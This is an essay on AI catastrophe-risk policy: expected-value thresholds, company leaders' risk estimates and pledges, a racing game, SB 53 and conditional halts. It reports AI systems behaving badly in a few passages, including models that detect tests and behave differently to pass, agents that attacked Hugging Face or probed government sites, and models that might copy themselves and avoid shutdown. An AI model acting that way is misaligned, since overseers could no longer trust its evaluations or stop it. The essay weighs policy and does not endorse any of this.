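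Politics probably mattered as well. Unlike AI, the collider did not threaten jobs or produce fake videos, so its opponents had no allies with other complaints. The plaintiffs also wanted to stop the machine altogether, which would have prevented physicists from learning most of what they hoped to learn. With AI, there are many possible measures between doing nothing and stopping.

Johnson names artificially intelligent machines among the threats that might lead to a similar court case. He proposes that judges who cannot follow the science examine the people and methods behind it, including signs of faulty work, credulity and bias. By that test, assurances from AI companies deserve less trust than CERN's, since the companies stand to make far more money if the public believes them.

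### Acting before the evidence is in

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts. The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI changes quickly while good evidence about its risks arrives slowly. If they act early, they may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait, they may leave people unprotected. The report does not recommend particular policies or settle on a probability of catastrophe.

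That account is more balanced than "not acceptable" because it also counts acting too early as a mistake. One way to reduce both mistakes is to decide now what evidence would trigger a costly measure later.

The halt from the first section could instead start only if a model fails a safety test. If the test catches 90 per cent of the models that would cause a catastrophe and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the others, the halt would probably not happen, so its expected cost is much lower. The policy then breaks even at a credence of about 0.7 per cent instead of 11 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should reject an immediate halt but support this one.

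The policy is less effective if the test misses dangerous models. If the test caught only 30 per cent of them, the break-even credence would rise to about 2 per cent, and the person at 1 per cent should no longer support the policy. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the most advanced systems now recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently to pass. His most urgent request to AI companies in that interview was that they not let an AI design its successor when they cannot tell whether it is honest or only pretending.

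## AI company leaders who warn of the risk and keep building

Dario Amodei wants the law to slow down the use of one AI to build the next, which is the step that worries Bengio. Amodei's own company, Anthropic, uses its models for that work. Survey respondents only have to state an opinion, but the leaders of AI companies also make decisions worth billions of dollars. Comparing what they say about the risk with what they do about it is therefore a good test of the hedging explanation.

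### One in four, one in five, one in ten

| Speaker | Year | Outcome | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Elon Musk, head of the AI company xAI | 2024 | AI ends humanity | Up to 20% |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |

All three think a catastrophe is less likely than not, but the risks are still substantial. Hubinger's figure comes to about 1 per cent a year, roughly the ordinary death rate in Jones's model. If Hubinger's figure is right, the average person is about as likely to die because of AI in the next ten years as from all other causes combined.

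Axios pointed out that almost nobody would accept a 10 per cent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The drug comparison is the weakest, because doctors do give dangerous treatments to patients who will die without them. Amodei started out as a biologist looking for cures, and he thinks AI is the most effective way to find them. But unlike those patients, the rest of humanity has not been asked to consent to the risk.

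In the first section's invented example, a halt is worthwhile above a credence of about 11 per cent. Amodei's credence is well above that and Hubinger's is at least close, so their support for precautions is easier to explain than their company's decision to keep building.

Part of the answer is that Amodei doesn't think the risk is fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". His 25 per cent may therefore be an average over good and bad choices. For example, if he thought the two equally likely and put the risk at 2 per cent after good choices, he would have to put it at 48 per cent after bad ones. Someone with those beliefs would strongly favour rules that force good choices but see little need for a halt.

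Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. That optimism became harder to share when Hubinger wrote in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

### From the July letter to the November proposals

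In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The 1,171 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They wanted the world to be able to slow development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

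On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

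More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the risk. According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree".

Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet, as Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Altman agreed within hours, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". At the end of the month, just after President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

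Amodei published more detailed proposals on 30 November. He wants a federal law that requires companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and audits, and give independent evaluators the access an employee would have. The government would be able to block a training run or a release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

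VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) describes the companies as begging to be "slowed down or stopped". "Stopped" is wrong about Amodei, who calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

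On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published the OpenAI memo *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and wrote that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### Insurance against being wrong

One reading is that these leaders expect to succeed and want protection in case they don't, which is the decision hedge from the first section. Amodei believes careful companies can build AI safely, but his researchers might miss something, or might be too invested in a model to admit it is dangerous. Outside evaluators and a government that can block a training run would do Anthropic little harm if he is right, and could prevent a disaster if he is wrong.

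This fits what he asks of Congress better than it fits what Anthropic did in February. The company's original 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge.

The pledge *was* the insurance. A homeowner who worries about fire doesn't cancel the policy because the neighbours have none.

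Dropping a promise to pause would make sense only if pausing were useless while other companies kept building, which is roughly what Anthropic argued. In its revised policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company warns that a pause by one developer could make the world more dangerous. The least careful companies would then set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research.

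### A game between two companies

One interpretation is that the companies face a collective-action problem, the prisoner's dilemma that Jones described. A company in that position could sincerely campaign for a binding rule and still race its competitors until the rule is in place.

Two equally capable companies, A and B, compete for business worth 20 units. If both race or both slow, each gets 10. If one races while the other slows, the racer gets 18 and the other gets 2. A catastrophe would cost each company 100 units. Its probability is 5 per cent if both slow, 12 per cent if only one races and 18 per cent if both race. Each company's payoff is its share of the business minus its expected loss from a catastrophe.

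| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −10, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets −10 | A gets −8, B gets −8 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (6 rather than 5) or races (−8 rather than −10). B faces the same choice, so both race and end up with −8 each. A law that made both slow down would leave each with 5, a gain of 13 units, so each should support it even if complying cost several units in delayed sales.

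Kaplan's conduct in 2026 fits this pattern. In February he told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In July he signed the letter asking for tools that would let everyone slow down together.

The example depends heavily on counting a catastrophe as a loss of 100 units, though. If A slows while B races, the risk falls from 18 to 12 per cent, which is worth 6 units to A, but A gives up 8 units of business. If A counted a catastrophe as a loss of 150 units, the lower risk would be worth 9 units, and A should slow down whatever B did. A loss of 150 units is not excessive for an event that might kill everyone, compared with 20 units of business.

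So competition by itself doesn't excuse racing by someone who takes extinction seriously. They must also believe that slowing down while others race would barely lower the risk, or would raise it. If the risk stayed at 18 per cent when only one company raced, A should keep racing for as long as B did, however bad the catastrophe would be. Anthropic's revised policy includes a claim of this kind, so the argument depends on whether that claim is true.

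The argument against pausing alone is more plausible for a long pause than a short one. A company that stops for two years will probably lose its best researchers and its influence over everyone else, while one that stops for six weeks will lose little of either and may ease the pressure on its rivals. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that Anthropic's racing induces other companies to race. If so, the risk would fall by more than Anthropic supposes if it slowed down unilaterally.

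If Anthropic's claim is true, a law might not be necessary. With the risk at 18 per cent whenever anyone races, A would get 5 units by slowing alongside B and nothing by racing ahead. Each company would then keep a promise to slow as long as it could check that the other was keeping it too, so the White House accord might be enough with good inspections. But Amodei writes that only a legal mandate can ensure that everybody complies.

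### Reputation

A leader who warns of catastrophe and keeps building can claim to have been right if disaster strikes and responsible if it doesn't. The warnings do the leader little harm as long as nobody acts on them, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay. They may also help sales. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics see talk of a threat to humanity as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful. Many people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

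These warnings are hard to explain as marketing, because a company trying to attract investors would not normally tell them it has no plan to keep its future product from killing them. In Washington the warnings seem to have backfired. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by October, lawmakers were losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a "monumental political liability". A public warning also helps anyone who sues the company after an accident, because it shows that the company foresaw the danger.

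Leaks from inside the companies are at least as alarming as the public warnings. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this, which is more alarming than anything in his proposals.

Amodei openly acknowledges that Anthropic benefits from looking responsible. He writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. Those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This strategy for making other companies safer depends on Anthropic's reputation, so evidence that the company benefits from its reputation cannot show that he is insincere.

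### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which a large company shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that Amodei's proposals impose fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" but that companies with many small, customised models cannot. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya had similarly accused Amodei in September of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

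Sacks is right that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If an audit costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on the audit, while a start-up with $50 million spends 40 per cent. Whether this applies to Amodei's plan depends on which companies the law would cover. He is asking for rules on frontier models, the most advanced ones, and few start-ups train those. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model would have grounds for complaint only if Congress set the threshold too low. Some safety advocates want a lower threshold because people can download small models and remove the safeguards.

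Other parts of Amodei's position are harder to explain as regulatory capture. Large companies usually prefer a single federal law that overrides stricter state laws. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and says he publicly fought an attempt in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every AI law. Neither position would protect Anthropic from its competitors, and the second could cost it a lot of money.

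A commercial motive is easy to find for almost anyone in this debate. Musk sells Anthropic data-centre capacity, so he gains when Anthropic does well. A slowdown can benefit a company that is behind if it has time to catch up, or a company that is ahead if the slowdown preserves its lead. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, and that objection would stand even if every executive were sincere.

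### What the companies have given up

Leaders' stated motives can't prove that their concern is sincere, but accepting costs voluntarily is some evidence of it, because a company that only wanted to look responsible would avoid expensive gestures. Anthropic and OpenAI have each accepted some costs that the law didn't require.

| Company | Costs borne alone | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks; 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones; outside evaluators with employee-like access | Dropped its pledge to pause in February; the wait is much shorter than the one it wants in law |
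| OpenAI | Halted training in July and again in September; slowed work on its Astra model in August | Both halts came after incidents involving its own agents |

Anthropic's delay is the better evidence of the two because no accident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect its model from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

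Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day he announced it, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A share price can move for many reasons, and investors may have thought that careful companies last longer. Still, it is hard to call the delay a painful sacrifice when the share price rose that day.

OpenAI's second halt came hours after it disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites, as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A company that cared only about its image might have done the same under that much scrutiny. But OpenAI also said it expected to pause again as AI develops, and outsiders can hold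 it to that promise.

In its reports on the autumn's calls, Axios mentioned no comparable delay at Google DeepMind, xAI or Microsoft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". So far these are only statements, though a company can hold back a model without announcing it, and Hassabis had earlier suggested that no company could slow down alone.

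Anthropic's wait is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. A company caught in the two-company game might well accept a short wait alone and a longer one if everybody shares it, but a company that only wanted to make a token gesture might do the same.

Lobbying over a real bill would be better evidence. The closest thing to a test so far is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, saying such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for amendments that softened it, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, although it would have covered xAI. The governor vetoed the bill.

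If Congress takes up Amodei's waiting period, its effect on competition will depend on which models it covers. A rule that made every company wait 90 days would keep the leader in front. If the rule applied only to models that advance the frontier, a company whose new model matched the leader's could start using it at once, and a lead of a few months might disappear within a generation or two. Anthropic has adopted this second version for its own 14-day wait. If Anthropic lobbied Congress for the same version while it was ahead, it would be asking for a law that helped its competitors catch up.

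## Agreements between people who disagree about the risk

Ezra Karger hoped that debate in the 2022 forecasting tournament would bring experts and superforecasters closer together on the risk from AI, but it barely did. In his interview with Rodriguez, he described experts citing a forecast from *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters answering that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Karger came to wonder whether he was asking the wrong question. He could have asked both groups whether there should be a liability regime for AI, which would make companies pay for the harm their systems cause. He thought they might have said "Yeah, of course" while still disagreeing about the risk by a factor of ten.

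He had no data on this, but liability is a sensible example because it costs a company less if its products are safe. Suppose a law makes a company pay for any $10 billion disaster it causes. A manager who puts the chance of one at 0.1 per cent a year expects to pay $10 million a year, and a manager who puts it at 20 per cent expects to pay $2 billion. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little to fear from that law, apart from lawsuits over smaller harms. Liability works badly for the largest disasters, though, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody can sue after human extinction.

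Karger also suggested testing any policy that relies on these forecasts by working out whether it is worthwhile using the superforecasters' number and then using the experts' number. If the answer is the same, the dispute doesn't matter for that policy.

Under the break-even rule, two people who differ only in their credence will disagree about a measure only if its break-even probability lies between their credences. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration ended with median credences of 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent. In the first section's invented example, both sides should therefore support the research programme, which breaks even at 0.1 per cent, but split over the halt, which breaks even at 11 per cent.

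Many measures also do some good that has nothing to do with catastrophe. If that benefit is worth B, the break-even probability becomes

p* = (C − B) / (r × L).

Suppose a law on reporting AI accidents costs 5 units and removes 1 per cent of the risk of a 10,000-unit catastrophe. Without other benefits, it breaks even at a 5 per cent credence in the catastrophe, so the two sides should disagree about it. If the reports also prevent fraud and hacking worth 4.9 units, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent and both sides should support the law. If these other benefits exceed the cost, even somebody with a credence of zero should support it.

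### The joint article of November 2025

Two rival groups of writers looked for measures like this in 2025. In April, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change the world about as gradually as electricity or the internet did. The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. Members of both groups then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The article grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

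Despite disagreeing about the risk, both groups want to require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety measures, and they want independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training. They support stronger protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. They also want governments to hire people who understand AI, and they think AI's spread through the economy is generally good.

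On some points the two groups gave different reasons or attached different conditions:

| Shared position | Kapoor and Narayanan | The *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in research on aligning AI with human values | Helpful, but other ways of controlling AI will also manage its effects | Extremely important, because other controls will probably fail against superhuman AI |
| Do not give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems | Controlling AI and deciding how to use it will remain human work | Handing over some decisions may make sense later, after rigorous proof that the AI is safe |
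| Watch for a secret, rapid improvement in AI | Real-world bottlenecks will probably prevent one, but they may be wrong | AI that automates AI research could well cause one |

The article contains no probability of catastrophe. It also contains no proposal for a pause, a ban, a liability rule or restrictions on who may download powerful models, so Karger's own example remains untested. An omission doesn't prove that the authors disagree, since they may never have discussed it. But everything they did endorse is among the less demanding precautions. For instance, they want auditors to evaluate models but don't say whether a bad result should stop a company from releasing one.

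Agreement among a handful of authors who set out to find common ground is also weak evidence of how everyone else would behave. Narayanan and Kapoor have written in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, about why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. The joint article isn't really a middle ground, because nobody had to move their forecast halfway towards the other side's to sign it.

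### Policy without p(doom)

Narayanan and Kapoor support these measures but don't give a p(doom), because they think governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers. They explain why in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology.

They argue that a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a sceptic: counting past cases, as insurers do with house fires; calculating from an accepted theory, as astronomers do with asteroids; and personal judgement. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no accepted theory of it, so only personal judgement is left, and a sceptic has little reason to accept somebody else's.

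Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise, or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions. They see government use differently because governments make people give things up. For example, some proposals would restrict open models, which anyone can download and modify. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a government could persuade the people who benefit from those models to accept such restrictions because of a speculative risk.

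They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible, which means B must be larger than C. This strict standard would rule out fire insurance, which is a waste of money if the risk of fire is negligible, and any measure that is useful only for preventing a catastrophe.

In a comment on the essay, a reader, Aryeh Englander, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it, as they had suggested. Englander was happy with policies that help at any level of risk but did not think the argument showed that governments should leave AI development unrestricted. That seems right, because a low estimate of p(doom) is as unreliable a basis for rejecting a ban as a high one is for supporting it.

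Narayanan and Kapoor instead want *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its cause. Hospitals that can keep working after a cyberattack are useful whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign army or an AI. Resilience also does not depend on restricting access to powerful models, which they think would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies.

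Defence works only if the defenders survive the first attack. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, rejects giving some risks a lower priority by labelling them "speculative". It also denies that controlling AI is enough if the AI is not aligned. If this is right, defenders who rely on AI may find that their own systems are part of the problem. For ordinary cyberattacks and epidemics, however, both sides have reason to want hospitals that are prepared.

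### Different reasons for the same rule

In the 1990s, Cass Sunstein called this sort of arrangement an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people accept a result, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without agreeing on the deeper principle. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the protection of endangered species as an example. People can vote for the same law because they feel a duty to nature, want stable ecosystems, or hope that an obscure plant contains a medicine. Another of its examples is strict liability, which makes people pay for certain harms even if they were not careless. Some people favour it because it is efficient and others because they think victims have a right to compensation.

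People also make the opposite kind of agreement, in which they accept a principle but not a view of what it requires. Sunstein notes that people all know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legislators often agree that a regulation should be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety", and let officials who took no part in the agreement work out what that means. The Statement on AI Risk is similar, because its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority without endorsing any particular policy.

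*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) says that when judges and lawyers can't agree on an abstraction, they tend to move to something more specific. People who can't agree on the probability of extinction could likewise discuss how many days a company should have to report an accident.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy, where researchers were split between those worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about much more powerful future systems. They thought an incompletely theorised agreement suited cases where people cannot soon settle an underlying dispute but urgently need to act. The dispute over p(doom) meets the first condition, given how little two months of argument changed the forecasts in the adversarial collaboration. Whether it meets the second depends partly on how dangerous one thinks AI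 is, and Stix and Maas admit that their proposal assumes urgency.

Their examples include rules on military AI and AI-generated disinformation. Someone worried about today's elections and someone worried about a future AI manipulating whole populations could both support a law against undisclosed manipulation.

Stix and Maas illustrate what unity can achieve with the scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists remained largely in agreement on concrete goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in 2003 and arguably lost influence over policy. A few selected cases can't show that unity caused the success, but legislators do find it easy to ignore experts who contradict one another.

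Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement like this may be brittle, because nobody has examined when it stops suiting each side. In the accident-reporting example, if the cost rises from 5 units to 6, the break-even probability rises from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. The person whose estimate is 20 per cent should still support the law, but the person whose estimate is 0.12 per cent should now oppose it.

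Quick agreement can also keep two groups from finding a better policy, because they may stop talking once they have settled on one.

Vague wording is probably the most common problem. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme that names its safety tests, which people can agree or disagree about, with the principle that developers should ensure responsible AI development. Everyone can sign that principle and carry on as before. Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome, because it hides the disagreement without producing a policy.

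### California's SB 53

California has turned several of these shared measures into law. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. But he thought the bill's focus on the largest models could give people a false sense of security. He asked a group of academics for advice, which they gave in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country.

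The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
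- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition specifies the size of the harm but not its probability, so people could vote for it without deciding whether the chance was one in ten or one in a million. Companies set and publish their own thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose such a risk.

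Fifty deaths is also far short of extinction, so a legislator could dismiss p(doom) entirely and still expect someone to use AI in an attack on that scale one day.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. About every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessments of models they use internally. All developers covered by the law must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger.

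Whether the law is worthwhile depends on how likely a disaster is and how much damage it would do. As a rough illustration, suppose compliance costs all the companies together $50 million a year, an invented figure, and disclosure removes 1 per cent of the risk. Preventing disasters that do exactly $1 billion of damage would not justify the law even if one were certain to happen every year, because the law would save only $10 million a year. A plague that killed a million people would be a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million a life, so the law would be worthwhile if the chance of such a plague were at least 1 in 2,000 a year. Supporters who judged the law by lives saved alone would therefore have to fear something much worse than the legal minimum, but nothing close to the end of humanity.

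Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators just before the final votes, lists a mixed group of supporters, including the AI Futures Project, Anthropic, the University of California, a privacy group from Oakland, the Parents Television and Media Council and a regional council of iron workers. The committee gives no motives for most of them, but the iron workers and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, probably did not have the same disaster in mind.

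Anthropic's stated reasons were that it already published this sort of information and that, without a law, companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. A company could make that argument at almost any credence in catastrophe, since it gains when its rivals have to meet a requirement it already meets.

The opponents included the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and other business associations. Four more groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In a joint letter that the committee quotes, three of these four complain about trade secrets and about a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. They also object that the bill overlooks small developers, who could build dangerous models too. They do not argue that a catastrophe is unlikely, and their last objection, taken at face value,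 is that the bill did too little about the risk.

So the fight was mostly over costs, and the sponsors repeatedly reduced them. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. SB 1047 would also have let the state penalise a developer whose model caused deaths or destroyed property. SB 53 has no equivalent penalty for the harm itself, though it punishes companies for failing to publish, report or follow their own plans. Liability may therefore be harder to agree on than Karger imagined, although Newsom's veto message was mostly about which models SB 1047 covered.

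The agreement has the vagueness that Stix and Maas warned about. Legislators set no standard for how safe a model must be, so a company with a weak plan complies if it publishes the plan and follows it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely can fairly call that inadequate. But the duty to report incidents within 15 days is specific enough for a court to enforce, and it would not exist if the sponsors had insisted on everything in SB 1047.

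### Where agreement ends

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 goes much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. People can evidently reach an incompletely theorised agreement on a drastic measure as well as a mild one. However, the signatories had not agreed on how to enforce the prohibition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was not really a ban in the usual sense and amounted to requiring adequate safety measures.

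At first glance, people with low credences should be happy to sign a prohibition on superintelligence. If superintelligence is a century away, they give up nothing until then, and if it is impossible, they give up nothing at all.

Officials can only enforce a ban on superintelligence against systems that exist, so they would have to decide which of today's systems are on the way to superintelligence and stop those. According to the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor see superintelligence as "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Anyone who holds that view would expect a ban either to do nothing or to block useful AI by mistake.

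This problem arose with the Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. According to the magazine Reason, it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason objected in its headline that this would criminalise today's AI. In November Casar named a narrower ban as a priority, on AI that builds better AI. That is closer to the joint article, which presents a shared view that a secret burst of self-improvement would be dangerous but asks governments only to look out for one.

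Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known opponent of strong precautions among people with very low credence in AI catastrophe. PauseAI's list of p(doom) values puts his below 0.01 per cent. That is too low to justify even the research programme in the first section's invented example, so his opposition to stronger measures is consistent with his credence.

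His arguments rest on more than the number. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research was counterproductive, and that debate about existential risk was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He has also argued that engineers could not have written useful safety rules for jet airliners in 1925 because nobody had built a jet engine. This is a claim about r, since if nobody knows what a dangerous AI would look like, rules written now will remove almost none of the risk it poses.

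That argument works better against detailed technical rules than against monitoring what companies build, because someone has to notice when AI's equivalent of the jet engine arrives. It has also become weaker since 2023, when there was no known example of a swarm of AI agents breaking into another company's systems. There has been one since July 2026.

LeCun also said that the leading companies wanted regulatory capture "under the guise of AI safety", and he has defended open models as a way to stop a few firms from controlling AI. A person could put p(doom) at 10 per cent and accept both points. Both are reasons to fear a bad law, and neither depends on how likely LeCun thinks catastrophe is.

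A high credence in catastrophe doesn't guarantee support for a ban either. Amodei opposes even a general pause, and the public is divided over one. To agree on more burdensome measures, people have to agree about more things, including whether other countries will comply and how much good AI would otherwise do.

### Starting with the measure

People who want an agreement would do better to discuss measures before probabilities. A group that starts with p(doom) may never settle whose forecast to trust, as in the exchange over Ord's book. It could instead start by asking whether everyone would accept a specific rule, such as a 15-day deadline for reporting accidents, and what would change their minds. If they all accept the rule, they don't need to settle the probability. If they don't, they can use Karger's check to see whether the probability is the reason.

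Questions about support for a precaution should also mention its drawbacks, which few pollsters did. People who support independent audits may change their minds if an audit delays each release by a month, and it is better to find that out before the law passes. Asking each side how large the drawbacks could get before it withdrew its support would also show how fragile the agreement is.

Reversible measures are easier to accept because a person who turns out to be wrong can undo them. They are better still if they produce evidence that could change either side's mind. Under SB 53, the state must publish an anonymised summary of safety incidents every year from 2027, and officials must review every year whether the definitions still cover the right companies. Several years of reports without serious incidents should reassure worried people a little, though companies may also be failing to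 report them. One alarming report could persuade a sceptic more than another eight weeks of debate would.

The two sides can agree to adopt more burdensome measures only if a trigger occurs, such as the failed safety test in the earlier example of a conditional halt. Disagreement about the odds makes this easier, because a sceptic who thinks the trigger is unlikely expects to give up little by agreeing. The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration saw only a 1 per cent chance that evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Suppose the sceptic promises to accept the 1,000-unit halt if evaluators reach that conclusion. By the sceptic's own figures, the promise has an expected net loss of about 9 units, compared with about 989 for an immediate halt.

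People who are worried about the risk would prefer a halt today, but if they cannot get one, a promise to halt if certain evidence appears is better than nothing. They can regard that promise as a real safeguard if they think the evidence is likely to appear before the disaster.

Both sides have to find the trigger informative. Karger told Rodriguez that the concerned group would also learn a lot from the outbreak of a long war between major powers. The sceptics would learn more from finding that an AI had deliberately swung a democratic election. A list of triggers that included both kinds of event would be harder for either group to dismiss.

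Someone outside the company also has to decide whether the trigger has been met. Anthropic wrote its own promise to pause and later dropped it. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer will usually be the first to judge whether that has happened. That may be good enough for a report to the state, but not for a rule that could stop a training run.
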